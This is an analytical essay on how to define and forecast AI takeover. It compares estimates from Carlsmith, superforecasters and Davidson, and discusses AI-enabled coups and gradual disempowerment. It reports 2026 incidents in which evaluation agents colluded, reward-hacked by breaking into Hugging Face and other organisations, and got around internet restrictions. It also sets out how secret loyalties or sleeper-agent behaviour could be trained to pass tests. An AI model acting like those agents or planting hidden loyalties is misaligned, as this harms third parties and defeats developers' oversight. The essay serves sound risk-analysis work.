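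Carlsmith expects many failures to stop short of takeover because people can respond to them. He imagines people containing a series of increasingly severe failures, in which AI systems steal money, manipulate people on a large scale or seize infrastructure. Developers might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on international bans. He points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning even though some had reasons to pursue it.

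Such corrections might not be enough. If AI capabilities grow very fast, there may be little time to learn from each failure. Safer systems may cost more or perform worse, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment and try to seize power only once other failures had weakened society enough to make it worthwhile.

Carlsmith also mentions a borderline case in which people might be unable to remove a misaligned system, perhaps because it had made too many copies of itself, and might have to share power with it. Humans would still have some power, so this isn't a takeover as defined here. But he thinks the situation would already be dire, because a system with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its share. A forecaster with a ten-year window could count this as no takeover while expecting one soon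 after the window ends.

### Where the superforecasters disagree

Carlsmith discusses the superforecasters' answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The superforecasters put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 10%, close to Carlsmith's 14%. But his estimate is ten times theirs for disempowerment and about 25 times theirs for catastrophe.

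Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates are close at the fourth premise partly by luck. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all be true, but much less likely that high-impact failures would follow. Even so, if surveyed, they would disagree little about the chance of "a disaster caused by power-seeking AI" but a great deal about the chance of takeover. They mainly disagree about how often people would contain the damage. Carlsmith's figures imply 60% of cases, and the superforecasters' figures imply 95%.

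The gap at the sixth premise is different because it concerns whether the outcome is terrible, given that nearly everyone has already permanently lost power. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, so he has less reason to defer to people who are good at predicting events. Someone estimating the probability of takeover should stop at the fifth premise, since including the sixth would lower the superforecasters' figure by more than half for reasons unrelated to who holds power.

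When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the probability that all six premises were true, they said 1%, five times the product in the table. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, for a window 130 years longer.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but didn't move far towards their numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight their record deserved on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did.

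In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising the overall probability from about 5% to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for each premise. The change could mean that he expected more failures or that he expected people to contain fewer of them. If his last two probabilities stayed the same, an overall 10% would imply that the chance of trillion-dollar damage rose from 14% to 26%. If that chance stayed at 14%, the probability that such damage leads to catastrophe would have to rise from 38% to 74%. These two readings imply very different views of how likely people are to contain a partial loss of control.

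### Does multiplying premises understate the risk?

Some critics think arguments with many steps produce misleadingly low probabilities, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may give later premises too little probability because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also be reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95% or 99%. If six premises each deserve 95% but a forecaster gives each 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%.

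Nate Soares, who argues that a takeover would kill everyone, reviewed Carlsmith's report and reached a probability of more than 77% using a chain of three steps. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from Soares's pessimism about alignment and about society's response to warnings. He also thought that optimists should be the ones who need a long chain of steps, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

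Carlsmith replies that a short chain of premises can hide how many things must happen before a catastrophe. To check his answer, he restated the argument with fewer premises and also in terms of things going well, and made his probabilities consistent across the versions. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so his total is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He is also unsure of the numbers and gives a range from 0.1% to 40%.

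The superforecasters' answers partly test the objection. Their direct estimate was five times the product of their median answers, as the critics would predict. But a group's medians needn't multiply to its median total, so the gap is only weak evidence that the superforecasters committed the fallacy.

The objection is strongest at the fifth premise. To estimate its probability, a forecaster has to assume that misaligned AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Safeguards would have failed on a huge scale, which suggests that they may fail again. Governments and the public would also be alarmed, which should make a strong response more likely. The superforecasters' 5% makes sense only if this alarm matters far more than the evidence of failure. I think 5% is hard to defend without a detailed account of who would contain such systems and how, though Carlsmith's 40% needs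 the same account.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI discovered a week later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

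Other cases soon came to light. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

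Whether the July attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the loosest one here, which Barrett and colleagues take from safety engineering, people lose control whenever a system operates outside its safety constraints.

| Definition | What has to happen | Did the July attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering, as Barrett and colleagues use it | A system operates outside its safety constraints | Yes |
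| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A system exceeds its intended scope or ignores instructions | Yes, unless harm to humanity is also required |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes if read literally, no as Stix and colleagues read it |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, above about $1.4 billion, that is hard to contain | Not on what the companies have disclosed |
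| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Carlsmith's fourth premise | Unintended power-seeking with very high impact, such as $1 trillion of damage | No |
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power | No |

Someone who uses one of the first two definitions could reasonably put the probability of loss of control at 100%, since by that definition it has already happened. That person could still give takeover a probability no higher than Carlsmith's or the superforecasters'.

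None of these incidents was a takeover, because the agents gained no lasting power over people. OpenAI could still contain its agents, stop training runs and decide what to release. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that any claim about losing it should state who lost control and at what level. Hugging Face lost some control over its own systems for a few days, and OpenAI lost control over what its agents were doing. Humanity kept control over its future, which is at a much higher level.

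Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a faulty AI system shut down a power grid, people would lose the ability to heat their homes, but the system would gain no control. Many such failures would together do a lot of damage without amounting to even a small takeover. By their definition, some loss of control has long been possible, and AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause it.

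### Are small failures evidence of a takeover to come?

An incident is evidence for takeover only if it is more likely to happen in a world heading for takeover than in one that isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance and thinks incidents like those of 2026 would happen in 90% of the worlds that end in takeover and in 60% of the others. Seeing the incidents should then raise the estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the incidents were equally likely in both kinds of world, even alarming ones shouldn't change the estimate.

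There are good reasons to think partial losses of control would be more common before a takeover. A takeover requires AI systems that can act against human wishes, tend to do so and have the opportunity, and all three conditions were present on a small scale in July. Hundreds of agents also worked together on something their developer hadn't approved. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the relevant behaviour as rudimentary, confined to particular laboratory settings, and usually unsuccessful or detected. That description is now out of date, since the agents reached a real company and their developer took a week to trace the attack to them.

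But the agents don't seem to have been seeking power. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This looks more like reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well, than like an attempt to control anything after the test ended. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skill, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned work, but they attacked the wrong targets. In the Anthropic cases, people had misconfigured the evaluations. Failures like these could be common even if no AI system ever develops broad, long-term goals.

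On the other hand, an AI could take over without wanting power for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for many goals, and the July agents broke into a company to pursue a very narrow one. I find this the most worrying feature of the incident, though breaking into a company is still very far from controlling the world.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control from power-seeking AI, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its result would hold outside the experiment.

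They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the properties received the same rating, including deception, which had the most support. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise and use facts about itself and its circumstances, because the strongest study found little of it and the others couldn't rule out memorised answers. The two studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions. No study gave strong reason to think its results would hold in the real world.

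The review covers only AI systems released up to mid-2025. The 2026 incidents fill one gap in the studies it reviewed, because they affected real organisations. But they are a worse measure of whether AI systems try to escape human control, since an agent that attacks a company to learn about a test may have no interest in escaping. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that AI systems will cross boundaries than that they will try to hold power.

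The incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's fourth premise, although they happened during testing and training, while his premise is about deployed systems. If someone who shared all his original probabilities raised the fourth from 65% to 90% because of the incidents, their estimate of the chance of disempowerment would rise from 5.4% to 7.5%. If they also took OpenAI's response as evidence of how quickly developers react, and lowered the fifth premise from 40% to 30%, that estimate would fall back to 5.6%. Their estimate of the chance of trillion-dollar damage would still be 19%, up from 14%.

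The response may not deserve so much credit. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack, but an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, as the Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company then announced a much broader pause. Carlsmith hoped that failures would lead to corrections strong enough to prevent worse ones. So far, the corrections have been real but haven't stopped the failures.

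Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and add that the moment when people lose control may be hard to identify in advance. The incidents most relevant to takeover would be those where AI systems kept resources they didn't need for their task, hid them from their developers and held on to them after people tried to take them back. Such an incident could provide more evidence about the fifth premise than a far more expensive accident, even if it cost much less than $1.4 billion.

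## Does it count if humans use AI to seize power?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their developer hadn't asked for. But AI systems that do exactly what they are told could also help someone bring down a government. Some forecasters include this in the risk of AI takeover, some estimate it separately, and others leave it out.

The fullest account of how people could use AI to seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or a single person uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. The term covers both sudden military takeovers and the gradual removal of every check on an elected leader's power by that leader. The paper assumes AI far more advanced than any available at the time. This AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning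 strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it would control robots that could fully replace soldiers.

### Why coups need people

Even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

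A few battalions can be enough to carry out a coup if nobody else steps in. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing each part of the military that the rest has already accepted the coup. This is why they seize radio stations and announce victory early. But the new rulers still need the country to function, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because people throughout society were dissatisfied with it.

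AI could remove both obstacles. Robots wouldn't refuse to fire on protesters unless someone had designed them to, and AI workers could replace people who went on strike. Davidson thinks the big change comes when AI can replace people completely, because a leader whose staff use AI still needs the staff. A plotter wouldn't need the whole military to be automated or loyal. Having 10% of its AI systems obey could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

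Forethought describes three routes to such a coup. The simplest is for a leader to demand AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and push this through during a crisis. Davidson believes this would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident it would be illegal, since the framers didn't have robot armies in mind.

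Another route is secret loyalty. If AI systems did most of the research at an AI company, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If the military used those systems to design its weapons, the executive might eventually control the weapons. Researchers have trained simple "sleeper agents", AI models that behave normally until something triggers a hidden goal. But Davidson and his co-authors thought in April 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. Davidson also points out that an automated army would run on hundreds of different systems. The executive would have to get the loyalty into enough of them without being caught by military reviewers, who are already looking for foreign sabotage.

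The remaining route is exclusive access to AI much more powerful than anyone else's. A few executives or officials could use it to hack into the army's robots, build weapons in automated factories with no human workers who might raise the alarm, or plan a political campaign that their opponents couldn't match. Such AI would also help with the other routes, for example by advising a president on how to get loyal systems adopted.

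### How a coup differs from a misaligned takeover

Much of this could also happen in a takeover by misaligned AI. The table compares the two.

| Step | Takeover by misaligned AI | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the aim | Training produces an aim that nobody intended | A person chooses the aim |
| Getting past safeguards | The AI hides its aim, or people overlook the signs | A leader overrides the safeguards openly, or has AI trained to pass the tests |
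| Gaining force | Control of military systems, hacking or secret weapons production | The same |
| Who rules afterwards | AI systems | A person or small group, if the AI stays loyal |
| Effect of solving alignment | Removes the cause | May make the coup easier |

Because the middle steps are similar, many of the same precautions help against both AI takeover and humans using AI to seize power. An audit for hidden goals could find one that arose by accident or one that an executive planted. Strong security makes it harder for anyone, human or AI, to tamper with training.

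Alignment research helps much less against open loyalty. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that alignment researchers are trying to make AI do what a person wants, so a president with a loyal robot army would be relying on their success. Davidson replied that a president might go ahead with a coup even if the problem weren't solved, as long as the AI seemed loyal and it wasn't widely known that alignment had failed.

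Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can successfully scheme on their own. A scheming AI would have to work out by itself what the tests were, how to pass them and when to act, whereas an executive could have a million AI researchers study the tests and train the system to pass them. If Davidson is right, human plotters should get more weight in a forecast for the next few years than in one for the whole century.

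Filan suggested one reason for hope, which is that an executive who has just seen that an AI can hide its loyalties should worry that it is hiding some from him too. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might keep some tests that the AI had never been trained to pass, and the company might already have accepted the risk of misalignment when it decided to release the system. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster than a cautious company would, so leaders who were seriously worried about misalignment might hold back. The probability of a coup therefore depends partly on how dangerous the plotters think AI is.

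### Davidson's 10%

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years was "10% or something". He said he was thinking about the United States, and that he would put the risk at around 2% based on existing political trends, ignoring AI. The 10% guess is the figure people quote for this risk, and the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, confirms it.

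The host of The Cognitive Revolution repeated both numbers in his introduction but left out the country they applied to. A listener could easily take 10% to be the chance of a coup somewhere in the world, or even of one group taking over the whole world. Davidson gave no number for the next five years, although the original episode lists that estimate as a topic. He said only that there was some risk, which depended on AI automating AI research very soon.

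He gave 10% for the United States again on AXRP, this time without a deadline, and called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would control extremely powerful AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more influence. He was less sure that a leader would do anything as outrageous as planting a secret loyalty in the AI, or that the plan would work. Giving those two steps 40% each produces 16%, and he settled on roughly 10%. He then noticed that the president and the companies were separate routes to seizing power, so perhaps he should add their probabilities, which would raise the total. The 10% is best treated as an informed but rough guess.

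It is also unclear how much of the 10% he attributes to AI. If it covers every coup in a world with advanced AI, comparing it with his 2% suggests that AI adds about 8 percentage points. If it covers only coups that couldn't have happened without AI, all 10 points are due to AI. The estimate may also include fairly ordinary authoritarianism. Davidson thinks today's AI could already help a government monitor and censor people, but that one person would need far more powerful systems to rule without anyone else's help. A country might recover from the first situation through an election or a revolt, but recovering from the second would be much harder.

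Dividing the 30-year figure by three doesn't give a figure for the next decade, because Davidson expects the danger to peak when AI is powerful but society hasn't yet built safeguards around it. He thinks the matter could be settled within a single four-year presidential term. If people then programmed AI systems throughout the government and army to keep power balanced, he thinks coups could become much less likely than they are today.

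Changing the territory a definition covers would raise or lower the estimate. Davidson thinks that China and Russia are at very high risk, although AI there might only cement the power of existing rulers, so his probability for a coup in at least one country must be well above 10%. His probability for a US coup that leads to world domination must be below 10%. If 30% of US coups ended that way (an invented figure), it would be 3%.

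This matters when people compare coups with AI takeover. The host of The Cognitive Revolution called human misuse "almost strictly more likely", at least in the near term. Davidson told AXRP that his probability of AI takeover was also roughly 10%. He didn't define takeover there, but the word usually refers to the whole world, while his coup figure covers one country. If he meant the usual sense, his figures may imply that AI systems are more likely than a human group to rule the world.

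### One forecaster's split

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He separately estimates about an 8% chance that people will use AI to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it "in other ways in the near future".

The 8% therefore covers more than human takeover. It could include terrorists who never take power but use AI to design a virus that kills everyone. It also has a vague time limit, while the 2.6% has none. If the two don't overlap, as "in other ways" suggests, they add up to 10.6%, and misaligned AI accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

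The blogger reached 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

- 90% that people build superintelligent AI agents;
- 30% that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned;
- 30% that researchers then fail to solve the problem by other means;
- 40% that no near miss leads people to shut the systems down;
- 80% that the systems are able to kill or disempower everyone.

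This calculation excludes a coup with obedient AI at the second step, where the blogger treats alignment as success. Carlsmith's chain of premises also excludes such coups, since it requires AI systems to seek power in ways that people didn't intend. The blogger's chain therefore leaves out about three quarters of the total probability that the blogger assigns to AI ending human freedom. The review also once calls the 2.6% the chance of extinction, although the definition includes disempowerment that people survive.

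Unlike the blogger, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced AI internally, counts both cases as one risk, that "AI systems—or the humans controlling them" could seize government power. That makes sense for its purpose, because an unmonitored system inside a company could be dangerous for either reason, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. But readers could infer little about the likelihood of either case from a probability for the combined risk.

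### Borderline cases

The simplest rule is to count a takeover as human if people control the AI, and as an AI takeover if they don't. Some cases are hard to sort even with that rule.

In a discussion of the Forethought report, Finnveden raised the case of a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that seem to obey him. The systems are in fact practically certain to end up in control, and they keep him in office for a while because a human leader is useful in dealing with other countries. Finnveden left open whether this is a human takeover or an AI takeover.

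A coup carried out with secretly misaligned AI is an AI-enabled coup as Forethought uses the term. It also meets Greenblatt's definition of AI takeover once the AI systems hold effectively all power in the world, because no human group really controls them. It is harder to say when the takeover happens. If unused power is enough for domination, as on the view Bales described, the systems may dominate the ruler while he still believes he commands them. A forecaster who waits for the systems to disobey the ruler might date the takeover years later, after a ten-year forecast window has closed.

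One way to decide whether a human seizing power with AI counts as an AI takeover is to ask who would win if the ruler and the AI systems wanted different things. This definition is clear, but it is a poor test in practice because the ruler himself would be wrong about who would win.

Suppose a company's executive secretly makes its AI loyal to him, and the AI then seizes the government on his behalf. The system looks misaligned to the company's other staff and its customers, who never intended this, but it does what the executive intended. Whether it counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions matter, which few definitions specify.

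Greenblatt's definition excludes this case because a human group controls the systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would also exclude it from loss of control, which requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might include it, since the AI would be ignoring its users' instructions and exceeding its intended scope. Forethought considers it a central example of an AI-enabled coup.

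The answer could change even if the AI's behavior doesn't. Davidson and his co-authors warn that coup leaders might use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. If an executive who led such a coup died and the systems kept enforcing his wishes, they would hold power and no living person would control them. This would look much more like an AI takeover, although the systems would still be doing what he wanted.

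A person who seizes power in the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world. Davidson suggests that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States. He thinks a democratic United States would be less likely than a dictatorship to dominate other countries, because some of its political factions care about democracy and trade, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad. A dictator could force those companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices and could run foreign policy for his own benefit.

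The first coup would count towards Davidson's 10% whatever happened next. If the AI stayed obedient, Greenblatt's definition would not count this as an AI takeover, even if the dictator came to rule everyone on Earth. Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, would also exclude the dictatorship, because a human would still be making the decisions. Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly damaged future could include it if it was permanent and arose soon enough. The catastrophe question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would exclude it unless most people died or the economy collapsed. Forecasters could therefore agree that one man will permanently rule the world with AI, and still disagree about whether that counts as the disaster they are forecasting.

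The dictatorship might also stay within one country. Davidson imagines China becoming a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship while the United States remains a democracy, with neither able or willing to conquer the other. More than a billion people could lose all political power for good, but this wouldn't meet any definition of takeover that requires control of the world.

### Does a human takeover prevent an AI takeover?

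To combine the two probabilities, a forecaster needs to know how one event affects the other. A reader of the Forethought report assumed that human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and argued that a successful human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if it also prevented any later AI takeover. On these assumptions, a human takeover would certainly destroy 10% of the future's value, while an AI takeover would destroy all of it. Human takeover would therefore be the better outcome if the chance of AI takeover without it exceeded 10%.

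Finnveden accepted part of this, agreeing that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. The coup would end the race between AI developers in that country. It would also be good evidence that alignment was working, because AI systems able to seize a country would have done so on someone's instructions and handed that person the power.

But he disagreed about which futures the coup would replace, arguing that most successful human takeovers would replace futures with no takeover. A plotter has to trust AI with enormous power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, since most people would oppose the plot. If the AI is misaligned, it gets an excellent chance to keep the power for itself. Coups that leave a human in charge would therefore happen mostly where the AI was already loyal, and an AI takeover was unlikely in those futures anyway.

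In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, 20 have misaligned AI. If nobody attempts a coup, the misaligned systems take over in half of those 20, so the chance of AI takeover is 10%. Now suppose that someone attempts a coup in a tenth of the futures with misaligned AI and a tenth of those without, and that the AI involved always seizes power. The plotter wins in the eight futures where the AI is loyal, and the AI keeps the power in the two where it is misaligned.

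Human takeover then has a probability of 8%, all from futures that would otherwise have had no takeover. AI takeover rises from 10% to 11%, which consists of the two failed plots and half of the 18 futures where misaligned AI gets no help from a plotter. The chance of either kind of takeover nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

The probabilities can be added because each future is classified by who ends up in control. A forecaster who instead counts every coup that seems to succeed at first would put human takeover at 10%, because that includes the two futures in which the ruler only thinks he is in charge and the AI later keeps the power. Adding this to 11% gives 21%, which counts those two futures twice.

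Someone who replied to Finnveden doubted that the remaining risk would be so low, because the race with other countries could continue and might still be reckless. Finnveden thought that a country capable of an AI-enabled coup might soon be able to end the international race too if it had a big lead, but conceded that this wouldn't work in a very close race. The critic also thought that an AI handing power to a human was weak evidence of loyalty, because people might be useful to misaligned systems during the first coup and for some time afterwards. If so, more human takeovers would later turn into AI takeovers, and the two probabilities would overlap more.

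Davidson's two figures can't simply be added to give 20% for "takeover". If he used the same time window for both, his chance of at least one of the two events would lie between 10% and 20%. Finnveden's argument suggests that it would be near the top of that range if "coup" means a coup that leaves a human in charge. But the coup figure covers only the US, while the other presumably covers the whole world. To estimate the chance that someone or something takes over the world, Davidson would first have to exclude US coups that never spread and include coups that began elsewhere and spread.

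### Which would be worse?

Whether people combine the two risks often depends on how bad they think each would be. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. Power would be more concentrated than ever before, and he thinks the contest for it would tend to select ruthless people. Even ten rulers would hold a wider range of moral views than one, and would have more need to compromise. Much would depend on whether a single ruler listened to advice and let other ways of life flourish.

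Human takeover may be milder than AI takeover because a human ruler is likely to care about at least some of what other people care about, while a misaligned AI may not. But a ruler who shares some human values may still not care about everyone. Another reader of the Forethought report feared for people outside the ruler's country, given how little people in rich countries now help those in countries suffering war or famine.

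Someone who thinks AI takeover and a human seizing power with AI are about equally bad has good reason to add their probabilities together. One commenter argues that the two risks look the same to an ordinary person, who may be killed whether or not the technology works as designed. But if a human dictator would be far less harmful than misaligned AI, as others may believe, separate estimates are needed, because a single total gives both outcomes the same weight.

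Separate estimates also matter for choosing policies. Davidson thinks most measures against coups either help against AI takeover or do no harm, but he sees a possible conflict over merging AI development into one national project. A merger could reduce racing and improve security, which might make AI takeover less likely. It would also leave the army and the government dependent on a single supplier, with no comparable rival to check its systems for secret loyalties. The merger could therefore lower the probability of AI takeover and raise the probability of a coup while the total stayed the same.

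## Must takeover be sudden and the work of one system?

Merging AI development into one national project would also leave fewer AI systems able to compete for power. Many people already picture an AI takeover as the work of a single system. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how one AI system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. If the system gained this lead quickly, nobody else would have time to catch up.

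Other definitions are broader. In *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, Clarke and Martin define AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems make "the most consequential decisions about the future" and have goals that aren't desirable by human standards. This definition allows any number of systems and any speed, and the systems don't have to break any laws. Because it also includes Bostrom's scenario, takeover is more probable under this definition than under his, by an amount that depends on how likely the other routes are.

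### One system or many

Many AI systems might take over together. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* starts from a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI improves fast but without sudden jumps, and people hand big parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly human abilities. One such assistant couldn't defeat humanity, but millions acting together might, even if they hadn't planned it from the start. Christiano has described how training could accidentally produce many influence-seeking systems that cause a disaster once they are capable enough.

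AI systems could also push people out of power while competing with each other. Whatever helps a competitor survive tends to spread, even if the result is bad for every competitor. AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that AI may intensify this competition. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell give the example of companies that automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies, which are also fast. Eventually the companies form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, and they become harmful.

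Nobody in this example planned to take over. It counts as a takeover if all that matters is who ends up with power, but not if an AI system has to seize power on purpose.

Whether one system could get far enough ahead to take over alone depends partly on how much advantage a lead gives. If AI sped up progress so much that a year brought as many advances as a century does today, a project one year ahead would have something like a hundred-year lead by today's standards. But if the whole economy sped up equally, rivals could also copy, spy and invent faster, and getting a year ahead might be as hard as getting a century ahead is now.

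According to *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, humans are less likely to lose power if there are several. That is plausible if the systems have different goals and each would suffer if another won. It is less reassuring if the systems can make a deal that leaves humans out, or if competition between them pushes humans aside.

### Are many copies one system?

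Developers can run thousands of copies of one AI model, each with its own task, instructions and memory. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses how to count them, which lawyers may need to do to decide who is liable for what an AI agent does. Forecasters also have to decide whether the copies are one system or many if their definition of takeover mentions a single system.

One approach is to count AIs with the same aim as a single system, so a million copies of a model that shared an aim would count as one. The copies come from the same training, so if that training gave one of them an unintended aim, the others probably have it too. They might pursue that aim together with little need to negotiate.

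Counting systems by behaviour can give a different result. Two copies of a model that represent a buyer and a seller have opposite instructions and may work against each other. Even agents that one developer runs in the same test may act differently. In the July 2026 evaluation, about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents didn't join the attack on Hugging Face.

The difference matters most when people rely on AI systems to watch one another. Suppose a government uses five systems to check each other's work, and each has a 20% chance of being misaligned (an invented figure). If those chances are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the five are copies of one model, they would share any misalignment, so the probability is 20%. For systems from different companies, the figure would probably be in between, because developers use similar data and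 methods.

A forecaster who says "a single system" should therefore say whether copies of a model count as one system. If they don't, the definition would exclude almost every takeover scenario, because a company with a very capable model would normally run many copies of it.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers who worked on AI safety and governance. They published a summary of the results in 2021. They wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. They asked each person to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

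- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book;
- training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence;
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe;
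- people cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Because these are medians, they don't add up to 100%. The averages were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other scenarios".

On average, respondents gave the two scenarios with many misaligned systems, together, about twice as much probability as the one with a single system. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and divides it as the average respondent did, would put takeover by one system at about 1.5%, or about 5% if the scenarios with many systems are included. Some of that increase may not be takeover, because the scenario about easy-to-measure goals only requires people to lose some influence.

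Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. The middle half of the answers for the single-system scenario ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

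About 69% of the respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single-system scenario since they started working in the field. They may have decided that it was less plausible or that something else was likely to happen first.

Surveys on this subject are often skewed by who chooses to reply. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* warns that in two earlier surveys of AI experts, people who thought the issue was stupid might not have answered. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had less of this problem because they surveyed people who already worked on AI risk. But their results are weak evidence of what other AI researchers think, and they predate ChatGPT by more than two years. They are best read as a record of how divided the field was at the time.

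### Losing power without a seizure

A takeover can be fast in one way and slow in another. AI systems might become far more capable within months while companies and governments take decades to hand over their decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions slowly weaken society until a single crisis brings it down. Christiano's forecast of takeover by misaligned AI also allows for delay, assigning 15 percentage points to systems that humans build and 7 to later systems that AI builds.

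Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose power even if no AI system tries to take it. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but mainly because these institutions need people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had an alternative.

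In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to paying workers. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because the buyers have earned money through their own work. If AI did the work instead, wages would stop being people's main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

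Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens, who pay taxes and serve as the soldiers and officials that even dictators need. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits with today's oil states, which depend less on taxpayers and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI would reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, because it could also replace the officials and soldiers.

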